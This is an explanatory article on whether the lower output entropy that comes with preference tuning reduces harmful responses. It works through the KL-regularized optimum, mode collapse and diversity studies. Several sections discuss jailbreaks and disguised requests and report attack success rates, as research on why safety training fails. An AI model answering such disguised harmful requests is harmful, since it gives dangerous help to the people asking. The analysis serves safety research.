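# Why lower output entropy after alignment training leaves failing prompts failing

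## How a model draws its responses, and the two places where failures can be rare

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, assigns probabilities to the ways the text could continue, and draws a continuation according to those probabilities. Developers of chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude put their models through a late stage of training, often called alignment or preference tuning, to make the responses more helpful and less harmful. This stage also tends to make the responses less varied. A tuned model asked the same thing ten times will often give nearly the same response each time, and researchers measure this loss of variety as a fall in *entropy*. Whether the loss of variety contributes to the gain in safety depends on how the harmful responses were spread over prompts before this training.

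### From probabilities to a response

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end.

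*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) defines a language model as a deterministic algorithm that maps a prompt and the tokens so far to a probability distribution, and the response as a random variable. The same prompt gives the same probabilities every time, and the only randomness is in drawing the response.

Operators can adjust this randomness. *Greedy decoding* removes it by always taking the most probable token. *Temperature* adjusts it by dividing every score by a number τ before the softmax. A τ below 1 concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a τ above 1 spreads it more evenly. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the top word's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, and it falls to 0.27 at a temperature of 10. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Chat systems mostly avoid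 greedy decoding because it produces generic, repetitive text, but safety benchmarks often use it.

### Output entropy

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a set of probabilities is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

measured in bits. (With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat.) Take two outcomes. At 50/50 the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have. At 90/10 it is 0.47 bits, at 99/1 it is 0.08, and when one outcome is certain it is zero. For the four words above the formula gives about 1.75 bits at temperature 1 and 0.29 bits at temperature 0.1.

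The formula uses only the probabilities of the responses. A prompt with two possible responses, a refusal with probability 0.9 and a harmful answer with probability 0.1, has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The entropy is the same if the harmful answer has probability 0.9 and the refusal 0.1.

*Output entropy* here means the entropy of a model's probabilities over whole responses to one fixed prompt. It is zero when the model gives the same response every time. There are too many possible responses to compute it exactly, so experimenters usually measure a stand-in, such as the entropy of the first token or the average entropy over all tokens in the response.

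### Preference tuning and the loss of variety

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a language model into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on instructions paired with correct responses. Finally, in *preference tuning*, people usually compare two responses to the same prompt, accepting one and rejecting the other, and training pushes the model towards the accepted kind. In their textbook's example, the prompt asks how to embezzle money. The accepted response is a *refusal*, which declines the request, and the rejected one begins to explain how.

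The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and its scores serve as the reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Both methods penalize the tuned model for moving away from the probabilities of a *reference model*, the model as it stood before preference tuning. The strength of this *KL penalty* is called beta, and a small beta allows large moves.

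*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracked the probabilities of the first token, which depend only on the prompt, and found that their entropy fell steadily during reinforcement learning while the responses grew more alike in meaning and style. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that much of the narrowing happens early in the response. Few plausible continuations remain after that, which would explain why changing the temperature and similar settings makes so little difference to aligned models. The narrowing also depends on context. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that five instruction-tuned models had significantly lower entropy per token when writing the assistant's turns of a conversation than when writing the user's.

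*Mode collapse* is the usual name for a model putting nearly all the probability on one or a few responses. In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early informal report, the pseudonymous researcher janus described an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, that answered "are bugs real?" in almost the same words on every draw at temperature 1 and strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number up to 100. Janus originally blamed RLHF, but later added a correction that OpenAI had apparently not trained that model with RLHF. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, attributes the collapse more to supervised finetuning on highly rated samples, the method OpenAI had used to make text-davinci-002, than to RLHF.

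### Failure probability

Nothing so far says whether a response does harm. For that a test needs a *judge*, the person or model that labels each response as harmful or not. Write x for a prompt and y for a response drawn for it. The *failure probability* of the prompt is then

$$p(x) = \Pr\left[\text{the judge labels } y \text{ harmful}\right],$$

the chance that a single draw turns out harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the same quantity under the name "elicitation probability" and estimate it in the obvious way, by drawing many responses and counting what fraction show the behaviour. Many of their prompts had a probability below 1% that was still not zero. Some were jailbreaks, prompts written to get an answer that a safety-trained model would otherwise refuse, and they looked like failures because most draws ended in a refusal.

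A *failing prompt* is one with p(x) of one half or more. One with a smaller but non-zero p(x) is an *occasionally failing prompt*.

Output entropy and failure probability constrain each other only loosely. A model that always refuses a prompt, but in many different wordings, has high output entropy and a p(x) of zero. Low entropy does force p(x) close to 0 or 1, because a consistent judge's label depends only on the response and so cannot be more uncertain than the response is. If the output entropy for a prompt is 0.1 bits, p(x) must be below about 1.3% or above about 98.7%, but the entropy doesn't determine which.

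The simplest case shows the push. Suppose a response is a single token, either a refusal or a harmful answer. Sampling at temperature τ changes a failure probability p into

$$p_\tau = \frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At τ = 0.5, a prompt that failed 10% of the time now fails 1.2% of the time, and one that failed 90% of the time now fails 98.8%. In both cases, the entropy drops from 0.47 bits to about 0.1.

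When a prompt has more than two possible responses, the tipping point can move away from one half. Suppose a prompt draws one harmful answer 40% of the time, and the other 60% is split evenly over sixty differently worded refusals. The harmful answer is the most probable single response, so a model that collapses onto its most probable response will go from failing sometimes to failing always. If instead one stock refusal has a probability of 40% and sixty harmful answers have 1% each, the model will collapse onto the refusal and stop failing. The result of collapse depends on which single response is most probable, and the total share of harmful responses is only a rough guide to that.

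### One failure rate, two models

How much the responses to one prompt vary is therefore a separate question from which prompts draw harmful responses, and an average failure rate doesn't separate them. If a test of 1,000 prompts, with one response drawn for each, finds 10% of the responses harmful, two very different models could have produced that result.

In case A, 100 of the prompts fail every time and the other 900 never fail. In case B, each of the 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of failing on each draw. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that with a single draw per prompt, each prompt's observed failure rate is either 0 or 1, so one draw cannot distinguish the two cases. Repeated draws from the same prompts can. In case B, the chance that a prompt has failed at least once after n draws is $1 - 0.9^n$.

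| Draws per prompt | Case A: prompts that have failed at least once | Case B: prompts that have failed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 10% | over 99% |

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, calls testing more prompts *breadth* and drawing more responses to each prompt *depth*. Standard safety benchmarks favor breadth, typically with one response per prompt. They can miss failures this way, since a prompt that passes on one draw may fail on the next, as *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports. Breadth alone still gives the right average in both case A and case B, which is enough for some purposes. If ten users each send a different prompt, picked at random, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 65% in either case. Jones and colleagues call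 this kind of figure the *aggregate risk* and distinguish it from the *behavior frequency*, the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds some threshold. With the threshold just under one half, the behavior frequency is 10% in case A and zero in case B.

The same split has a standard form in statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of a test score into a part that comes from which questions the test happens to include and a part that comes from the randomness of the response to each question:

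$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2].$$

In Miller's notation, x is the expected score on a question, not the question itself. If a harmful response scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, the total variance of a single score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both cases. All of that variance is between prompts in case A and within prompts in case B.

Lower entropy can reduce only the variation within prompts. In case A, every response to a given prompt already gets the same verdict, so the wording may become less varied, but the 100 failing prompts still fail. In case B, each prompt is more likely to get a safe response than an unsafe one. If the single most probable response to each prompt is also safe, a model that always gives that response will pass all 1,000 prompts, and the failure rate will drop from 10% to zero. Anyone who argues that low entropy is good for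 safety has something like case B in mind.

Most models presumably fall somewhere between, with failure probabilities spread over the range. Miller calculates how temperature zero (greedy decoding) affects such a spread, using true/false questions answered in a single token. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, greedy decoding "rounds" each question to always right or always wrong. The average accuracy stays at one half, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average accuracy rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

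If we restate the lopsided example in terms of failures, the prompts' failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 2/3. Greedy decoding cuts the average failure rate from 33% to 25%, which looks like progress on a benchmark. But the quarter of prompts that started with a failure probability above one half now fail on every draw. A low-entropy model may therefore be reliably safe on one prompt and reliably harmful on another, and an average over prompts will not show this.

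The question is whether the fall in output entropy that comes with preference tuning reduces the number of failing prompts by itself.

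## What the training objective does to each prompt

If training fully optimizes its objective, the mathematics of preference tuning shows how the model's responses to each prompt change. Real training stops short of that, but the ideal case shows which way the objective pushes those responses.

### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the probability that the reference model gives to response y, and $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability after tuning. Training looks for the π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

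$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

R(x, y) is the reward, which in RLHF is the score from the preference-predicting model, or *reward model*. The inner average is over responses sampled from the model being trained, and the outer average is over the training prompts $\mathcal{D}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the same responses. It is zero when the tuned model's probabilities match the reference model's, and it grows as they become more different. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses the objective in this form, which has a separate term for each prompt, so the best probabilities can be solved for one prompt at a time.

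For a single prompt, the term inside the outer average rearranges into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities $\pi^*$ add up to one. The left part doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, go through this derivation, which was already standard. Matrenok and colleagues list DPO among the methods that fit a model directly to the same $\pi^*$.

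At the optimum, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

### Two responses to the same prompt

Dividing the optimum for one response by the optimum for another removes Z(x):

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

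The relative probability of two responses depends exponentially on the gap in their rewards divided by beta. Suppose the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. At a beta of 0.1, that response ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. At 0.01, it is about 22,000 times as likely. At 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor is more than $10^{43}$.

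People might barely be able to tell these two responses apart, and a reward model could easily rank them in the wrong order by a margin of 0.1. The optimum still gives practically all the probability to one of them. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that solving the problem correctly should lead to mode collapse, so better optimization or more data wouldn't prevent it.

When the reference probabilities differ as well, beta determines how much extra reward a response needs to offset a lower reference probability. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a response with a reward of 0.75 has a reference probability of about 1.7%, and a response with a reward of 1 has about 0.26%. The two become equally likely at a beta of 0.132, and the higher-reward response is more likely only below that value.

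If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of beta. This is usual in training on mathematics problems, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a toy model with 100 possible outputs. The reference model favoured one correct answer over another by a factor of 15, and the factor was still 15 after training.

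Entropy can still fall a lot when all correct answers earn the same reward. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 2% and a wrong answer 38%. With a small beta, training nearly eliminates the wrong answer, and the correct answers rise to about 97% and 3%, keeping their original ratio of 30 to 1. Entropy drops from 1.09 bits to about 0.2.

### Harmful and safe responses as groups

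For safety, the individual wording matters less than the judge's label. Summing $\pi^*$ over all the harmful responses to a prompt, doing the same for the safe ones and dividing gives

$$\frac{p^*(x)}{1-p^*(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{1-p_{\text{ref}}(x)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid \text{harmful}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid \text{safe}\big]}.$$

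Here $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the prompt's failure probability under the reference model and $p^*(x)$ is that probability at the optimum. Each average is taken over the responses in its group, weighted by how likely the reference model is to give them. The new odds of harm are therefore the old odds times the ratio of these averages, which compares rewards on that one prompt, and output entropy doesn't appear in the formula.

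Matrenok and colleagues' results include the simplest case, where every success gets a reward of 1 and every failure gets 0. The odds of success are then multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 55 when $\beta$ is 0.25.

When rewards vary within each group, they are exponentiated before they are averaged, so the highest-scoring responses in each group dominate the comparison. If beta is still 0.25, consider a prompt that draws a harmful response 20% of the time. Every safe response scores 0.5. Of the harmful responses, 99% score 0, and the other 1%, which are of some unusual kind, score 2. The average harmful response scores only 0.02, but the odds of harm still rise fourfold. The failure probability goes from 20% to 51%, nearly all of it from the unusual kind. A reward model can therefore rank the two groups correctly on average and still push a prompt towards harm.

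### Two prompts with falling entropy

The next example uses two prompts, again with a beta of 0.25 and equal rewards within each group. Prompt A is a plainly worded harmful request, and the reward model scores refusals 1 point higher than harmful answers. Prompt B disguises its harmful request, and the reward model scores the harmful answer 0.5 points higher than the refusal.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
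|---|---|---|
| Failure probability before tuning | 20% | 60% |
| Reward gap | safe response ahead by 1 | harmful response ahead by 0.5 |
| Odds of harm multiplied by | $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$ | $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ |
| Failure probability after tuning | 0.5% | 92% |
| Two-outcome entropy before | 0.72 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Two-outcome entropy after | 0.04 bits | 0.41 bits |

The two-outcome entropy, which is the entropy of the label (harmful or safe), falls on both prompts, and its average drops from 0.85 bits to 0.23. Output entropy falls by the same amount if harmful outputs are as varied as safe ones. But average harm rises from 40% to 46%. Taking the fall in entropy as a sign of safety would be right for prompt A and badly wrong for prompt B.

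Prompt B was a failing prompt before tuning and still is one. If it had instead started as an occasionally failing prompt, with a failure probability of 40%, tuning with the same reward gap would have made it a failing prompt by raising that probability to 83%, while lowering its entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.65.

Making a prompt fail less often can also raise its entropy. Suppose a prompt draws a harmful response 98% of the time, which gives a two-outcome entropy of 0.14 bits. If the safe response's reward is higher by 1, training lowers the failure probability to 47% and raises the entropy to almost 1 bit. If the safe response's reward is higher by 2, the failure probability drops to 1.6% and the entropy is 0.12 bits. That is nearly the largest safety improvement possible for one prompt, but comparing entropy before and after training would barely reveal it.

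In another case, the reward depends only on tone, not on harm. Before training, half the responses in each group are warm and half are flat, and the reward model gives 1 for warmth and 0 otherwise. At a beta of 0.25, training raises the warm share from 50% to 98% in both groups. For a prompt that failed 20% of the time, the entropy over the four combinations of tone and label falls from 1.72 bits to 0.85. The failure probability stays at exactly 20% because both averages in the odds formula grow by the same factor.

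That result depends on the harmful answers and the refusals starting with the same mix of tones. Refusals can be curt, so it seems plausible that 80% of the harmful answers are warm but only 20% of the refusals are. In that case, the same reward for warmth raises the failure probability from 20% to 48%.

### Why the reward can favour harm

The analysis so far takes the rewards as given, including the higher reward for the harmful answer on prompt B. A reward model could produce that ordering by weighing several goals at once. Suppose the harmful answer beats a refusal by 1 on helpfulness, and the penalty for harm is 2 when the reward model fully detects it. The refusal then scores higher by 1, as on prompt A. If the disguise cuts the penalty to 0.5, the harmful answer scores higher by 0.5, as on prompt B. Wei and colleagues call this kind of conflict "competing objectives" in *Jailbroken*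 (2023), an early analysis of why safety training fails.

The other cause in their analysis is *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, so a model can understand requests in many unusual forms. Safety training covers much less, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes it as prone to overfitting to the patterns in its limited data. As a result, the model can competently answer some prompts that safety training never covered, including disguised requests like prompt B.

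Fixing this barely improves the objective, which is an average over training prompts. If prompts like B make up one in 10,000, then raising the reward on them by a whole point adds 0.0001 to the average, about as much as raising the reward on everything else by 0.0001. How often a prompt appears doesn't change its optimum, but it matters a lot for a model with limited training and one set of weights for all prompts. If a prompt never appears in training, the model's output on it doesn't affect the objective, and its behaviour there is a side effect of training on other prompts.

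Reinforcement learning also has difficulty with prompts that already fail almost every time. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt (the direction and size of the change that training makes to the model's weights) is close to zero when the rewards of its responses hardly vary, whether they are nearly all good or nearly all bad. With just two possible responses and a softmax over their scores, the gradient towards the better one is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the failure probability. This product is 0.25 for a prompt that fails half the time, 0.02 at 98% and 0.001 at 99.9%. Low entropy on a failing prompt therefore makes it harder to fix, because the model almost never samples a safe response for training to reinforce.

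Matrenok and colleagues describe a related bias in what training improves. Average reward rises by about the same amount when a success rate goes from near zero to 0.1 as when it goes from 0.9 to 1, though the second improvement is often much easier. The KL penalty also favors prompts that already mostly succeed. Cutting a failure probability from 10% to 1% requires a divergence of 0.07 nats, while the same nine-point cut from 99% to 90% requires 0.14. Training under these conditions should therefore first fix prompts that fail only occasionally, and leave many of those that usually fail still failing.

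### A statistical account of disguised requests

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, model this gap between the prompts in training and the prompts people can write. They split each prompt into a *concept*, what the request is about, and a *query*, the wording around it. *Direct* prompts are those that could appear in the training text. Many other prompts would not appear there but are still *plausible*, meaning a person could understand them. The main assumption is that the concept alone determines which responses are possible, and the query only shifts probability among them. Disguising a harmful request therefore makes existing harmful responses more likely without adding new ones.

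Their first theorem concerns pretraining: a model that has learned its training text well will reproduce the harmful material in it when someone asks directly. The second concerns the model after alignment. Su and colleagues count a prompt as jailbroken when harmful responses have a total probability above some small threshold, so their bar is far lower than one half. They then assume that rewording can move the model's output probabilities up to a distance ε towards harm. Under these assumptions, the chance that a jailbreaking prompt exists is at least

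$$1 - \gamma_s\big(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)\big).$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity $a_\epsilon$ grows with ε and with the ratio of possible harmful responses to safe ones. Su and colleagues argue that harmful responses will always be plentiful, because there are so many ways to phrase them and people can write only a limited number of safe examples. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how densely alignment has concentrated the model's output on safe responses more than ε away from any harmful one.

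The theorem is weaker than its title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", suggests. Su and colleagues assume the distance ε and don't derive it from anything about language or models. If $\gamma_s$ is large, the bound also falls below zero and rules nothing out. Low entropy could let a model escape the bound this way, since tight concentration makes $\gamma_s$ large, but only if the model concentrates deep inside the safe region. If it concentrates on a harmful response instead, it is already jailbroken without any rewording of the prompt.

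The KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to a reference model that still gives harmful responses some probability, so on harmful prompts it limits the change that training is meant to produce. Su and colleagues address this with a variant of DPO in which the reference model sees each harmful prompt with a safety reminder attached, while the model in training sees the original. In the odds formula, this lowers the old odds of harm and leaves the reward comparison unchanged.

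They tested the variant on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests, and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that drew a harmful response. On HarmBench, the average rate over direct requests and ten kinds of jailbreak was 44.5% before preference tuning, 42.0% after ordinary DPO and 37.0% with the variant. On the first 100 AdvBench requests, the rates were 40.1%, 28.4% and 20.9%. Scores on a test of general helpfulness were 6.3, 6.8 and 6.6, so the variant improved helpfulness slightly less than ordinary DPO did.

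The breakdown for ordinary DPO on HarmBench somewhat resembles prompts A and B. The success rate of direct requests fell from 32.3% to 27.5%, but the rate rose by 0.5 to 4 points for five of the ten kinds of jailbreak. The changes are small and have no error bars, and only one kind of jailbreak became more effective on AdvBench, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Su and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, yet the three models' failure rates differed by several points, and none came near zero.

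### Why no probability reaches zero

The optimum multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of R/β, which is positive for any finite reward. The softmax gives every token some probability, so every finite response starts with a reference probability above zero. No finite reward can therefore eliminate a harmful response while the KL penalty applies. At a β of 0.25, moving a prompt from a 20% failure probability to one in a million requires a reward gap of about 3.1.

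Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, prove this for a setting in which one model learns to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another learns to catch them. They present the result as a guarantee against mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and conclude that the objective is designed to produce mode collapse. The two results are compatible because they define mode collapse differently. Juneja and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if every response has a probability above zero, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward response to have a high probability. If a high-reward response is $10^{43}$ times less likely than its rival, the model has avoided collapse by the first definition but not by the second.

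The guarantee does little for a failing prompt, because it ensures only that a safe response remains possible, even if no user ever sees one. It also leaves a small probability of a harmful response on prompts that are now nearly always safe, so one could still appear with enough samples.

### Where real training departs from the optimum

Some training runs remove the KL penalty by setting beta to zero. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several large examples. The optimum then puts all the probability on the responses with the highest reward. Most of these runs train on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The penalty remains common where the reward comes from a model of people's judgments, because without it training tends to exploit that model's mistakes.

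Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that models rarely train to convergence and typically stay fairly close to where they started. The table above therefore shows the shifts at convergence, and a real model may move only part of that distance, by an amount that differs between prompts.

The equal-rewards result is the least accurate in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. According to the formula, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities should not have changed. Across a range of betas and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

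Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that looks at the path of training and not at its endpoint. Consider training on reward alone, in very small steps, with a softmax over outcomes. Let $a_i$ be the *advantage* of outcome i, its reward minus the current average reward. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

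Training weights each outcome's advantage by how often that outcome already occurs. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer 60% of the time, a refusal 30% and gibberish 10%, and the reward model gives 1 to the harmful answer and the refusal and 0 to gibberish. The average reward is 0.9, so the harmful answer and the refusal both have an advantage of 0.1. Multiplying by probability gives 0.06 for the harmful answer and 0.03 for the refusal, so the harmful answer becomes more likely relative to the refusal. At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, the two would keep their 2 to 1 ratio and the harmful answer's probability would be at most 67%, but training on reward alone pushes it higher.

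Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which seems too strong for preference tuning. In this example, the advantages shrink as the gibberish disappears, so the drift slows, and a KL penalty opposes it. The drift is still bad for failing prompts, because when the reward model scores a harmful answer and a safe one the same, training may favor whichever was already more common, even though the formula for the optimum leaves their odds unchanged.

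In other training methods, the objective itself can have this tendency. Nicolicioiu and colleagues analyse a form of self-distillation in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a sample correct answer. They show that, even at its optimum, this training can widen the gap in probability between two equally correct responses, because the sample usually resembles the more common one.

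The derivation also treats each prompt's probabilities as separately adjustable, but a real model uses one set of weights for all prompts. Training on ordinary requests therefore changes the responses to prompts outside the training set, and can make those responses less varied too. Refusals learned on plain requests like prompt A may carry over to disguised ones like prompt B, but the tendency to answer whatever looks harmless may carry over too. The formula can't predict which effect will be stronger, because it has no term connecting one prompt to another.

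## Training experiments on diversity and on harmful responses

Experiments on real models can test effects the formula leaves out, including how training on some prompts changes responses to others. Most measure either how varied the responses are or how harmful they are, so evidence about a link between the two usually has to come from comparing separate studies.

### Variety for one prompt and across prompts

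*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison that later work builds on. The researchers trained LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to summarize Reddit posts, first by *supervised finetuning* (training on example summaries) and then by RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the finetuned model and 16 from the RLHF model, all at temperature 1.

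They measured two kinds of diversity. Write $O_i$ for the 16 summaries of post i, $o_i$ for the first of those summaries, and D for a score of how much the texts in a set differ from one another. Then

$$\text{per-input diversity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-input diversity} = D(\{o_1, \ldots, o_N\}).$$

Per-input diversity measures how much the responses to one prompt vary, so it is a stand-in for output entropy. Across-input diversity measures how much responses differ from one prompt to another.

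RLHF sharply reduced per-input diversity on two of the three scores that Kirk and colleagues used, one based on word sequences and one on meaning. Diversity across inputs fell much less. The third score, which counts how often the summaries contradict or imply one another, barely changed. The trends were the same in OPT, another model family, at several sizes. Initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions showed no meaningful differences, possibly because the scores suit short texts better than long ones.

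Neither kind of diversity measures the number of failing prompts. A model that declines every harmful request with the same sentence has almost no across-input diversity on those requests, while one that answers them all has a lot, because each answer is about a different subject.

When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, per-input diversity and summary quality both fell further. The drop in diversity conflicts with the theory of the optimum, under which a stronger penalty should restore diversity.

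The RLHF model also kept much more of its quality than the finetuned model did on multi-step instructions unlike those in training. So training can narrow the responses to each prompt and still teach something that carries over to new prompts. The experiment measured quality, as judged by GPT-4, but didn't measure harm.

### Where the variety goes

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised finetuning, so their diversity results leave out whatever the finetuning itself had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started from the pretrained model. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each training stage. All 13 checkpoints in the study have about 7 billion parameters, and they belong to three lines:

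- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their developers finetuned them on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, then applied DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
- **Instruct** models start from the finetuned Think model. They go through a second finetuning on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
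- **RL-Zero** models skip finetuning and DPO. Their only training after pretraining is reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and measured how far apart the final answers were in meaning. The table gives the average change over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

| Line | Finetuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
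|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The amount of diversity that DPO removed depended on the earlier training. It removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little left by then. The second finetuning in the Instruct line restored a median of 40% of the diversity that the first had removed. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to its broader mix of sources, though they note that retraining an already collapsed model may have its own effects.

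Another score estimates how many really different answers a set of 16 contains. It fell from about 3.4 for the pretrained model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models, and to 1.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a story-writing task, the Think model's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A measure of wording alone could therefore miss the loss of varied meaning.

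Some training barely reduced diversity. The RL-Zero models kept at least 71% of the pretrained model's diversity on every task, with a median of 94%, and nearly all of it on story writing. The variant trained to follow formatting instructions kept 99% on average. However, the RL-Zero models were much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. DPO slightly increased diversity on a few mathematics and coding tasks, and reinforcement learning increased the Think model's diversity on most tasks.

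Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity using only correct responses. On IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% did. Whether narrowing mostly removes mistakes or good alternatives depends heavily on the task.

Two of their tests show how concentration affects errors. On GSM8K, the pretrained model got 56% of the problems right, and taking its most common answer out of 16 raised that by 24 points. Most of its mistakes were therefore occasional, as in case B, and making its most common answer more likely would have helped. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered the score because that answer was often the misconception. This happened with every model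 they tested, so it doesn't show that post-training made the misconceptions the most common answers. A failing prompt has the same structure, with a harmful response in place of the misconception.

### The early dissent about RLHF

The follow-up to janus's post attributed mode collapse more to supervised finetuning than to RLHF. It compared three OpenAI models on prompts that asked for a random number. The collapse onto 97 appeared in the finetuned text-davinci-002 but not in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. On one prompt, the pretrained model had the lowest entropy, and on a handful of other prompts the models showed no consistent order. The follow-up also argued that the KL penalty should keep an RLHF model's entropy close to the reference model's, while ordinary finetuning usually has no such penalty.

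The Olmo 3 results support half of this claim. Supervised finetuning can remove more variety than any later stage, as it did in both the Think and Instruct lines. But the reinforcement learning in those lines used checkable answers instead of human preferences, so the results can't rule out RLHF as a cause of lost variety. Kirk and colleagues tested RLHF directly, with the same starting model and task, and found that it caused a substantial further loss of variety after finetuning. Their result with stronger KL penalties also weakens the argument based on that penalty.

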